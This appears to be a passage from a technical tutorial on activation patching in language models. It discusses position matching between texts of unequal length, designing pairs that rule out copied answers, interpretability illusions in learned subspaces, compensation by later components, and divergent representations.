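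None of these studies copied activations from one text into a run on another. RATE concerns reward models, Ravfogel and colleagues studied changes to the model itself, and Itai and colleagues studied directions averaged over many texts. The warnings about wording still apply to transplants. Averaging over 64 pairs weakens differences that vary from pair to pair, but transplanting a whole activation carries all of them over at once, so it is more important that the two texts in each pair match.

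The *Casino Royale* questions also differ in length. This didn't matter to Itai and colleagues because they used only the activation at the final token, but it would matter in a transplant at any earlier position.

### When token 14 is a different word

The simplest way to transplant is to copy each token's activation into the same position in the other run. This fails as soon as one text has an extra token. In the museum reports, everything after the stolen object is one place later in the source:

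| Position | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | It | . |
| 14 | was | They |
| 15 | hanging | were |
| 35 | the | for |
| 36 | no token | the |

Copying the source's activation at token 14 into token 14 of the base puts the activation for "They" where the base has "was". The error is worse at the end of the text, because the base ends at position 35, where the source has "for". In a late layer, the activation at "for" encodes the next word, "the", so the transplanted run would probably answer "the" instead of "coins". The researcher might conclude that the model has no usable record of the theft, although the transplant didn't test that.

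Matching words by their role solves part of the problem. Copying the activation at "They" into the position of "It" replaces one pronoun with another, but the activation comes from one position later and may encode that position too. Padding the shorter text with filler makes the lengths equal but adds a new difference. Replacing the source with random noise keeps the length the same, but the noise doesn't describe another world.

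### Discarding unequal pairs

Many researchers drop pairs whose lengths differ. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how language models recover from damaged prompts. They damaged questions and passages by deleting words, replacing them with common words such as "the", shuffling the letters inside words, or inserting irrelevant sentences. The right answer stayed the same, so these pairs don't differ in a world-state variable, but the problem of matching positions is identical.

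Deletions and insertions change the number of tokens, so Garg and Beck used only replacements and misspellings in the transplants. They also excluded any pair whose two versions still had different token counts. Restoring the activations at damaged words had a larger effect than restoring those at undamaged words in early layers, but a smaller effect in later layers.

These results don't show whether models recover from deletions in the same way, although deletion was one of the two most harmful kinds of damage. The remaining misspelled prompts may not be typical, because a misspelled word often splits into more tokens than the original, so the transplants probably over-represent words that have the same number of tokens when misspelled.

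*What's in a Name?* (2026), which replaces drug names with invented ones, applies an even stricter filter. The four versions of a prompt in each set must have the same number of tokens, both in the drug names and overall. The probability of the answer must also differ by more than 0.1 between two of the versions. This left 168 sets.

The choice of model can reduce the need for such filters. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without first writing out its reasoning, partly because the reasoning would shift the tokens after it.

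For the museum report, discarding pairs of unequal length would keep the mirror and reject the three gold coins. This filter favours facts that take the same number of tokens in both versions. A fact that needs an extra clause in one version never enters the experiment, so the results can't show whether the model handles it the same way.

### Aligning labelled spans

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) divide each prompt into spans by role instead of counting tokens. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the subject is "war". In another prompt the subject is "Black Plague", and the method treats the two words as a single position.

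The aim is to find which connections between a model's components matter for a task. Each connection gets a score at each position, which estimates how much the output would change if that connection carried its value from a different prompt. If $g_x(e')$ is the score of connection $e'$ in prompt $x$, the score of a connection $e$ between two spans is

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

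where $D$ is the set of prompts and $f_x(e)$ contains the token-level connections in prompt $x$ that belong to those spans.

Adding up scores over the whole prompt would be simpler, but it causes two kinds of error. In *cancellation*, a connection that scores +100 at one word and −100 at another totals zero and looks unimportant. In *overestimation*, a connection that scores 10 at each of 20 words totals 200 and ranks above one that scores 100 at the only word that matters.

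Haklay and colleagues measured both errors in GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". To measure cancellation, they ranked the connections by the sum of their signed scores, and then by the sum of the scores' absolute values. To measure overestimation, they compared the ranking by the sum of absolute values with a ranking by the largest absolute value. The figures show how much of the top of the ranking changed between methods, and the figures in brackets show, for comparison, how much changed when they kept the method and used different prompts.

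| Part of the ranking | Change from cancellation | Change from overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% (3.9%) | 17.5% (3.6%) |
| Top 5% | 13.4% (2.4%) | 14.6% (2.1%) |
| Top 10% | 12.1% (2.3%) | 12.4% (2.2%) |

Ignoring position replaces about one in six of the connections that seem most important. The same errors could affect a transplant experiment that averages its results over all positions.

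The choice of spans also affects the results, and there is no single correct set to check against. A language model given no information about the network under study put all four digits of the first year into one span, whereas human researchers separated the first two digits from the last two. Compared with the researchers' spans, the language model's spans gave a less accurate description of the network's behaviour when only a few connections could be used, but a more accurate one when many could.

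Every prompt must also contain the same spans in the same order. This works for variations on one sentence pattern, but a collection of real news reports would rarely meet the requirement, since one report might begin with the thief and another with the police.

Transplants also need a match between token positions within each pair, which the spans don't provide. The spans match different prompts with each other so that their scores can be combined, but within each pair the method still subtracts one run's activations from the other's position by position. Labelling "a painting" and "three gold coins" as the stolen object doesn't determine which of the three activations should replace which of the two. One option is to copy only the activation at the last token of each phrase, which can include information from the words before it. But that transplant could fail simply because the model stores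 the fact at one of the other tokens.

### Transplanting only at the last token

A researcher can avoid the problem of differing text lengths by transplanting only at the last token, which every text has. Variengien and Winsor (2025) did this in *Look Before You Leap* with 18 language models and 15 sets of prompts. Each prompt combines a context, such as a story, with a request, such as a question about the city where the story takes place. Within a set, every request makes sense for every context.

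Suppose the base is the museum report, which asks what the police are looking for. The source is a different story with a different question:

> A burglar took a radio from the village school on Friday. The theft took place on

The table shows what Variengien and Winsor found in Pythia-2.8B when they copied the activation at the last token, and what the same pattern would mean for this example:

| Layer of the transplant | What determines the answer | Answer in the example |
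|---|---|---|
| Before layer 13 | the base's question and the base's story | painting |
| Layers 15 and 16 | **the source's question and the base's story** | **Monday** |
| After layer 27 | the source's question and the source's story | Friday |

When the transplant is made in the middle layers, the model answers the source's question about the base's story. Neither text gives that answer by itself, so the transplant can't have copied a finished answer. Variengien and Winsor call this *request patching*. It worked in 98 of the 106 model and task combinations they tested. It also worked when one prompt had the question before the story and the other had it after, so the activation seems to encode the question's meaning, not just its wording or position.

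But request patching transfers the question and leaves the described world unchanged. Suppose the base and source are the painting and coin reports, which end with the same question. A transplant in the middle layers should then have no effect, because the request is already the same. A transplant in the late layers should change the answer to "coins", but by then the activation may contain only the finished answer. If a model works this way, transplants at the last token can't reveal, at any layer, whether it recorded the theft while reading the story. The earlier box experiments by Tang and colleagues fit this pattern, since models seemed to gather the relevant facts only after the question named a box.

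*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) loosens the restriction by copying an activation from any position in the source into the last position of the other run. With the museum reports, a researcher could copy the activation at "coins" and see whether the answer changes. A change would show that the last position can use this information, but not that the model normally moves it there. Testing the activations within the story still requires two texts whose words line up, such as the reports about the painting and the mirror.

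## When can a transplant succeed for the wrong reason?

In the first two-box pair, Box A holds an apple in the base and a coin in the source. The predicted answer, "coin", is also the source's answer, so a late-layer transplant at the last token could succeed by copying that word, without transferring any information about the boxes. The same activation might produce "coin" even in an unrelated text, such as one about gardening.

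### Copying a finished answer

A different source can separate these explanations:

> Box A holds the coin. Box B holds the ring. Box B holds the

The source's own answer is now "ring". The base still has an apple in Box A, a key in Box B and a question about Box A. The result of a transplant at the last token depends on what the activation carries:

| What the activation carries | Answer with the old source | Answer with the new source |
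|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | apple | apple |
| The contents of Box A | coin | coin |
| The finished answer | **coin** | **ring** |
| Which box the question is about | apple | key |

The old source gives only two answers for four explanations, while the new one gives a different answer for each. The general rule is that the predicted answer should differ from the answers of both the base and the source. With $H$ for the causal model and $V$ for the variable, as before,

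$$H_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) \neq H(b) \quad\text{and}\quad H_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) \neq H(s)$$

Otherwise, a site that carries nothing, or only the finished answer, could pass the test.

The rule is easiest to meet when the two texts differ in something that comes after the variable, such as a later operation. In an example from *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), the base reaches 2 after its first step, then adds three to get 5. The source reaches 12 after its first step and ends at 11. If a transplant carries the intermediate number, the model should add three to 12 and answer 15, whereas a copied answer would be 11. The transplants in this study changed some answers, but never to the predicted one. According to the study, its count of answers matching the source also includes cases where the model already gave that answer without a transplant. The base's and source's answers should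 therefore also differ from each other.

Csordás and colleagues built letter sequences backwards from a target. These sequences nearly always meet the rule, because the target mixes symbols from both inputs. Tao and colleagues use classification tasks, where the predicted answer is the source's class written in the base's label words. If the source uses different label words, copying its answer does not count as a success.

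A transplant is most likely to succeed for the wrong reason at the end of the text, where the activation may already contain the answer to the question. With a causal mask, the activation at the word "coin" can't depend on a question that comes later, so it can't contain the answer.

### Position, name or pointer?

Even if a transplant doesn't copy the finished answer, several different signals could produce the predicted one. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how language models connect words that belong together, such as a person and the food they love. They designed pairs in which three possible signals lead to three different answers:

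| Place in the list | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The base's answer is "tea" and the source's is "pie". The researchers copied the whole activation at the last token from the source into the base:

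| What the model uses from the activation | Its value in the source | Answer in the base |
|---|---|---|
| The position of the person in the list | second | jam |
| The name in the question | Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the answer | the word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing | none | tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the three signals positional, lexical and reflexive. The pointer helps the model find the word "pie" in the text rather than supplying the answer itself, so it is useless if the text doesn't contain that word.

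A model needs such a pointer to answer questions like "Who loves tea?" The answer, "Tim", comes before "tea", so with a causal mask the activation at "Tim" can't record what Tim loves, and the model can't find him by looking for tea there. But the activation at "tea" can store a reference to "Tim", which the model can retrieve when the question mentions tea.

The researchers tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups, each consisting of one person and the things that belong to them. In Gemma-2-2b, position almost fully determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group, but explained only about 20% of the answers for groups in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the transplanted position, which suggests that the model represents position only imprecisely there.

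Most of the tasks had three items in each group, such as a musician, a style and an instrument. To supplement position, the model relied mainly on the pointer when the question asked for the first item and mainly on the words in the question when it asked for the last. It used both when the question asked for the middle item.

### How well do the signals explain the answers?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three signals in a causal model that gives each group $i$ a score:

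$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups indicated by the position, the name and the pointer. The name and the pointer each add to the score of a single group. Position adds a bell curve, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. The curve's width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. The weights $w$ are learned from the transplant results.

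With 20 groups there are 8,000 combinations of the three indices. The researchers made 150 transplants for each and averaged the language model's probabilities. They then compared these averages with the causal model's predictions, using a similarity score equal to 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The score ranges from 0 to 1. These are the results for Gemma-2-2b on the music task:

| Causal model | Question about the first item | Second item | Third item |
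|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Blurred position alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full model averages 0.95. Exact position alone averages 0.44, which is worse than treating every group as equally likely. This score understates how much position matters, because the exact version puts all its probability on one group and scores badly whenever the language model picks a neighbour. Blurring the position raises the average to about 0.76, which closes more than half of the gap to the full model.

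### Why short lists made position look sufficient

Earlier studies had generally concluded that models find the answer by position. The clearest evidence came from texts with only two or three groups, such as Prakash and colleagues' restaurant stories with two characters. Position works best for the first and last groups in a list. A list of two has no groups in between, and a list of three has only one.

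Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated their transplants with every list length from 3 to 20 groups. As the lists got longer, position explained less about the middle groups. To check whether longer texts caused this, they padded the shorter lists with filler sentences until every text was as long as one with 20 groups. The pattern barely changed, so the number of groups matters more than the number of words.

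Short lists also offer too few possible answers. In the example above, the three signals and "no effect" each predict a different food, which requires at least four groups. With only two groups, some of these explanations must predict the same answer, and a researcher could credit the wrong one. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested cases where position and another signal predicted the same answer, the model consistently gave that answer. Pairs like this would give position a very high score without showing that the model relies on it alone.

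The amount of text between the groups can also affect the result. The researchers inserted sentences with nothing to track, such as "this is a known fact", adding up to 500 tokens between neighbouring groups. The results stayed much the same even when this made the text ten times longer. With more filler, the name in the question had less influence and position had slightly more, although the position signal also became less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, there was almost no usable position signal for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Varying the wording of each group did not change the findings.

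### Testing the pointer with a missing word

The four-person pair breaks the design rule in one respect, because "pie" is both the source's own answer and the word that the pointer picks out. A base run that produces "pie" could therefore have received either the answer or the pointer.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore made a second design in which the source's answer doesn't appear in the base. In their example, Ann loves cod in the source, and the base is the same list as before, which doesn't include cod. If the transplant copies the finished answer, the model should output "cod", but if it copies a pointer, there is no "cod" in the base for the model to retrieve.

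The model did not output "cod" after a transplant at the layer used in the main experiments, but it did after a transplant one layer later. The later result rules out the possibility that the model suppresses words missing from its text, and the difference between the layers supports the claim that the earlier one carries a pointer. A researcher who chose the next layer would have copied the finished answer instead.

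The base in this example also asks about Ann, so its ordinary answer is "ale". A transplant that carried over the name in the question would also produce "ale", so this pair can't distinguish that from a transplant with no effect. The pair can help detect a copied answer, but it can't replace the original design.

In a further test, the researchers blocked the last token from attending to the pointer's target. The transplant then no longer produced that word, but a transplant one layer later still did, when the model had already retrieved the answer.

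### A whole activation carries several things

The last-token activation in these experiments carried a position, a name and a pointer together. It may also carry information about the model's progress. *Beyond the Training Horizon* shows this in looped transformers, small networks that apply the same layers repeatedly. The input gives a starting entity and a list of relations to follow in order, such as from a person to her employer and then to the employer's city.

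In one kind of looped transformer, the answer position stores the current entity while attention moves along a list of relations, one relation per pass through the layers. Replacing the sixth relation's activations with its activations from a later pass made the model skip that relation and apply the seventh instead, even though the text, the relation and its place in the list were unchanged. This happened in all 58 test cases for each of four later passes. The later activations seem to mark the relation as already used.

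The researchers estimated this mark as a direction in the activations. On longer inputs, they replaced the fourteenth relation's activations with those from after its use, which reduced the model's accuracy at that step to 9.4%. Adding the direction back raised accuracy to 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same size had no effect.

In a second kind of looped transformer, each intermediate entity has its own position. After further passes, the model's output layer could still decode one such entity correctly 96.9% of the time, but the model could hardly use it, and the score for the correct next step fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a single direction raised the score to 0.698. Transplanting the whole activation moves both the entity and whatever makes it usable, so the transplant's effect may come from either.

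Predicting a specific answer helps rule out wrong reasons for success. In another experiment on the first kind of transformer, the researchers replaced the activation at the answer position with one from a different input. If the activation carries the current entity, the model should apply the base's next relation to the source's entity. It did so in every test case at the fifth step and in 95.2% at the fourteenth, although training had covered no more than 11 relations. A mark of progress alone could not supply the right entity. The result shows that the activation carries the entity, but it may carry other information too.

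### A direction the network doesn't use

One way to carry less is to transplant only a subspace. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, the altered activation is

$$h' = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations in the base and source runs. Researchers often find the direction by distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains it so that transplants along it produce the predicted answer. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a direction can work even if the network doesn't normally use it.

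The longer version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives an example with three neurons. The network receives a number $x$, multiplies it by (1, 0, 1) to get the three neurons' values, and then adds these up with weights (0, 2, 1):

$$x \;\to\; (x,\,0,\,x) \;\to\; 0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$$

The network therefore outputs its input. Neuron 3 does all the work. Neuron 1 also contains the number, but the output ignores it. Neuron 2 could affect the output, but it is always zero. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, transplants have these results:

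| What is transplanted | Neuron values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | **5** |

The last transplant gives the predicted output without changing neuron 3. The base and source differ along this direction only because of neuron 1, but adding the difference along the direction also raises neuron 2 to 2, a value it never has in an ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues call neuron 1 causally disconnected, neuron 2 dormant, and the result an interpretability illusion.

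They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the earlier kind of prompt about Mary and John, where the right answer is "Mary". They looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first. They trained one direction in the hidden activations of an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and another in the residual stream after the same layer. They then measured how much each transplant reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name is ahead on average.

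| What the researchers transplanted | Reduction in the lead | Share of answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | **46.7%** | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream at the last token | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

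Transplanting the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, but transplanting one direction within it nearly halved that answer's lead. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't influence the MLP's output. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the corresponding test. The researchers found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, so the existence of such a direction is little evidence of what the MLP has learned.

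Makelov and colleagues expect an MLP's hidden layer to contain many directions that reflect differences between the inputs but have no effect on the output, because the hidden layer usually has four times as many dimensions as the residual stream it writes to. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, because the information has to pass through it to reach later layers. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice, and chooses subspaces that are as independent of each other as possible rather than those with the largest effect.

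### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that the test that removes the disconnected part can rule out a direction that everyone considers correct. Geiger is also an author of the published version of the paper they criticise.

Their example is neuron 3 in the small network. Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). A transplant along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the original effect, so neuron 3 would also be an illusion by this standard.

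The 20% figure holds only if the shortened vector isn't rescaled. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5. Rescaling the misleading direction does the same, because a network with one output has only one direction left after the ignored part is removed. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than neuron 3 does. Either way, the test doesn't identify the misleading direction in this network. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, whose MLPs write to 768 dimensions.

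The labels also depend on how one describes the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of the small network's hidden layer can make the misleading direction look like the correct one. But they argue that in a real transformer this rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream, so their argument depends on treating these components as separate units. Wu and colleagues regard the effect as a fact about the network's geometry that interpretability methods should be able to discover.

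The two sides also disagree about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues interpret the MLP direction's reversal of only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. A 50% reduction in the right name's lead can be trivial. If its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the model's answer stays the same. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reversed about 70% of answers by intervening in the residual stream and 4% by intervening in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues consider the MLP's effect large for a single component.

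Another experiment by Makelov and colleagues had a stronger effect. They trained a direction for each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, in the larger GPT-2 XL. Transplants along these directions often changed the recalled fact, although transplanting the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair, so training could have produced a direction that only returns the source's answer, which is the copied-answer problem again. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others. The published version of Makelov and colleagues' paper also suggests that the effect is strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset.

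Makelov and colleagues show that transplanting a subspace can produce the predicted answer even when transplanting the whole component does not. The reply shows that removing the disconnected part is not a reliable way to define an illusion, and that the MLP direction would have failed the usual test based on the model's answers. Neither point depends on whether "illusion" is the right word.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

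A learned direction can also have an effect of the right kind that is too large. On CausalGym, a benchmark for transplant methods, the typical DAS score is two to three times the score for transplanting the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, argue that the excess comes largely from how the directions are trained, so the higher score may not show that DAS isolates a variable more cleanly.

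They prove that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. In the three-neuron network, the effects add up exactly. The misleading direction raises the output by 4, and the direction perpendicular to it, between neuron 1 and the negative of neuron 2, lowers it by 4. Transplanting neurons 1 and 2 together therefore has no effect, and neuron 3 accounts for the whole increase from 1 to 5.

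DAS usually trains a direction to make the predicted answer as likely as possible, which favours parts whose effect the rest would normally counteract. In film reviews where the answer changes from "great" to "terrible", a direction learned just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B had three times the effect of replacing the whole input. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, from maximising the effect to matching the effect of replacing the whole input. This removed most of the excess across fourteen models.

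Searching in the residual stream doesn't prevent a transplant from succeeding for the wrong reason. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS sometimes had an effect at residual-stream sites where transplanting the whole activation had no significant effect. Makelov and colleagues trained their residual-stream direction to maximise the difference between the two names' scores, so its larger effect (140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation) isn't evidence that it isolates the order of the names more cleanly.

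## When can a transplant fail although the model uses the variable?

Suppose a researcher copies the contents of Box A from a story with a coin into a story with an apple, and the model still answers "apple". This is a *true negative* if the model doesn't store the contents of the box at that site. It is a *false failure* if the model does use the variable but something else keeps "coin" from appearing. These are the main causes of false failure:

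| Cause | Why the predicted answer doesn't appear |
|---|---|
| The model misreads the source | The transplant carries a wrong value |
| Both worlds lead to the same answer | The question doesn't depend on the change |
| The site is too early | The model has not yet put the variable there |
| The site is too late | Other positions have already read the variable |
| The model keeps several copies | Later layers use a copy that still has the base's value |
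| The text still states the old fact | The model looks the fact up again |
| Later components push the other way | They cancel part of the effect |
| The altered activation is abnormal | Later layers respond to it in an unusual way |

Copying activations between positions that don't match, as can happen with texts of unequal length, also causes false failures.

### Problems with the pair

If the model wrongly answers "key" on the source, a transplant that works perfectly should also produce "key". Keeping only pairs that the model answers correctly reduces this risk, but a correct final answer doesn't guarantee that the model computed the variable. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* includes a program in which a number starts at 9, rises by four and then falls by four. A model could answer 9 without computing 13, so there would be no 13 to transplant.

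Two different worlds can also lead to the same answer. If the question is whether Box A is empty, the answer is "no" whether the box holds the apple or the coin. A researcher who counts changed answers would then record a failure even if the transplant worked.

### Missing the right layers

In one of Prakash and colleagues' restaurant stories, used as the base, the right answer is "coffee", the second drink mentioned. The source story reverses the order of the characters and containers and has new drinks. Its answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. In Llama-3-70B, transplants at the last token in layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the base. After layer 56, they changed it to "tea". The earlier layers carry a pointer to the drink's place in the story, and the later ones carry the drink itself. A researcher who tried transplants only after layer 56 would miss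 the pointer, although the model had just used it.

A transplant may work only in a narrow band of layers. In another experiment, the researchers transplanted at the word for the drink, to change which character and container the model connects with it. This produced the predicted answer in layers 33 to 38, so testing only every tenth layer would have missed the effect. Before these layers, the model has probably not yet gathered the information at that word, and after them it has probably already copied the information to the last token. The board edits that had no effect in the last layers of Othello-GPT may also have come too late.

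### Reading the old fact again

A transplant changes activations but not the text, so the model may still find the old fact where the story first states it. Take this base:

> Box A holds the apple. Box B holds the key. Swap their contents. Box A holds the

The answer should be "key". The source has "coin" in place of "key", so its answer should be "coin". The researcher expects the model to have updated its record of both boxes by the end of the swap sentence, and so transplants the activation at that sentence's full stop in a middle layer.

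| Position | Text | Activation in the transplanted run |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Box A holds the apple. Box B holds the | the same in both original runs |
| 11 | key | from the base, **still encodes the key** |
| 12–15 | . Swap their contents | from the base |
| 16 | . | **from the source, may encode the coin** |
| 17–19 | Box A holds | later layers can draw on positions 11 and 16 |
| 20 | the | later layers can draw on positions 11 and 16, and produce the answer |

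Attention lets the last token read position 11 directly, so the answer depends on where the model looks. Comparing three transplants can help to show this, provided that the last token has not yet read the object in the chosen layer:

| What the last token uses | Transplant at 11 | Transplant at 16 | Transplant at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object at position 11 | coin | key | coin |
| An updated record at position 16 | key | coin | coin |
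| Both | key or coin | key or coin | coin |

Suppose the model still answers "key" after a transplant at the full stop. If it uses both positions, this is a false failure, because the old fact at position 11 has outweighed the new record. If it uses only position 11, this is a true negative for the full stop, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores what Box B held.

In Oh and Demberg's swap stories, models mostly look up the object at its first mention. Transplanting the activation at the full stop after the swap had a weak effect, limited to one box. Transplanting at the final colon had a stronger effect for questions about any of the three boxes. If the full stop held a complete record of the world after the swap, a transplant there should have changed the answers about all the affected boxes.

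Another experiment tested the lookup itself in Gemma-2-9B by transplanting only the attention pattern of a group of heads. This changes which positions the heads read from but not the content at those positions. In one test, the source's answer was at a different place in the list from the base's answer, and the transplant raised the score of the base's object at the source's place by 6.79. In a control, the source had new objects but the answer was at the same place, and the new object's score rose by only 0.26. These heads seem to direct the model to the object's original mention.

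### Later components that push back

Even if a transplant changes the right site, later parts of the network may reduce its effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed the output of one attention layer, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation in many later layers of different models, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

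Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later components don't switch on in response to the damage. They already oppose the signal in an ordinary run, and removing the signal removes their opposition. To test this, the researchers asked four language models whether statements were true or false. They set an important neuron to a series of values between its value in the base and its value in a statement with the opposite answer. If $\lambda$ is 1 at the base's value and −1 at the source's, a later component's contribution to the base's answer is approximately

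$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\mathrm{own}$ is the part that doesn't depend on the neuron. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component is a *counterweight*. An invented example shows how a counterweight can make a transplant fail. Positive numbers favour the base's answer and negative ones the source's:

| Contribution | Base run | After the transplant | Source run |
|---|---|---|---|
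| The transplanted site | +4 | −4 | −4 |
| Other routes | +3 | +3 | −3 |
| Counterweight | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| Total | **+5** | **+1** | **−5** |

The transplant reverses the site's contribution, but the model still gives the base's answer. Without the counterweight, the total would be −1 and the answer would change.

The researchers tested 81 later components, of which 68 responded to the neurons' values, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. They had chosen components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

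In Gemma-2-9B, transplanting two neurons from the opposite statement cut the right answer's lead by 54%, from 9.50 to 4.38, summed over a true statement and its false counterpart. The right answer still stayed ahead on average. Counting only changed answers could have hidden the importance of these neurons, so scores are worth measuring too.

### Activations that no input produces

A transplant can combine parts of two ordinary activations into one that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call the result a divergent representation. In their simplest example, an activation has two coordinates, and every ordinary activation lies within a circle of radius $r$. If the source is at $(r, 0)$ and the base is at $(0, r)$, taking the first coordinate from the source and keeping the second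 from the base gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre.

They prove that the same problem arises for nearly every shape. The exception is a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes, because combining coordinates from points inside the box always gives another point inside it. Replacing an entire activation avoids the problem at that site, but the new activation may still be an unusual match for the activations at other positions.

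Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in three existing methods. One adds the average difference between two groups of activations, another rebuilds activations from learned features, and the third is a version of DAS. In all three, the altered activations were further from the ordinary ones than two samples of ordinary activations were from each other, even in methods that changed the model's behaviour as intended.

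Divergence is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. For example, if the next step multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ doesn't change the result, because $W(h+v) = Wh$. Divergence can be harmful if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that stays inactive on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues stress that the same divergence may be harmless for one claim and harmful for another, because a claim about the network's final answer can hold even if a claim about how the network reached it doesn't.

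They illustrate a hidden pathway with a small network that chooses class A if the total output of three units is positive. There are two kinds of A input and two of B. The intervention adds the average difference between A and B to each B activation:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
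| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered B, first kind | 0 | 0 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| Altered B, second kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds for both kinds of B, but for the first kind it works through unit 3, which no ordinary input activates.

Unit 3 can also make an intervention fail. Grant and colleagues add a class C to the network, whose score is the output of unit 3 plus a context signal $c$, minus 1. The first altered B scores 0.25 for both A and B, and ties go to A. But when $c$ is 0.9, it scores 0.4 for C, so the answer is C. An ordinary A input of the first kind also scores 0.25 for both A and B, but at the same $c$ it scores only −0.1 for C, so the answer is A. A researcher who tested only with $c$ at 0.9 would record a failure, although the intervention works when $c$ is small. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change.

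There is less evidence that divergence makes transplants fail in practice. In a synthetic task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained a DAS alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another. Higher divergence in training was associated with lower test accuracy and accounted for 73% of its variation. This is a correlation in a very simple network, so it doesn't show how often divergence causes failures in language models.

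To reduce divergence, they add a *counterfactual latent loss* to the training of DAS. For each transplant, they find ordinary inputs whose variables already have the values that the transplant should produce. They average the activations on those inputs to get a target $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$, and penalise the altered activation $\hat h$ for differing from it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\mathrm{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\mathrm{CL}})$$

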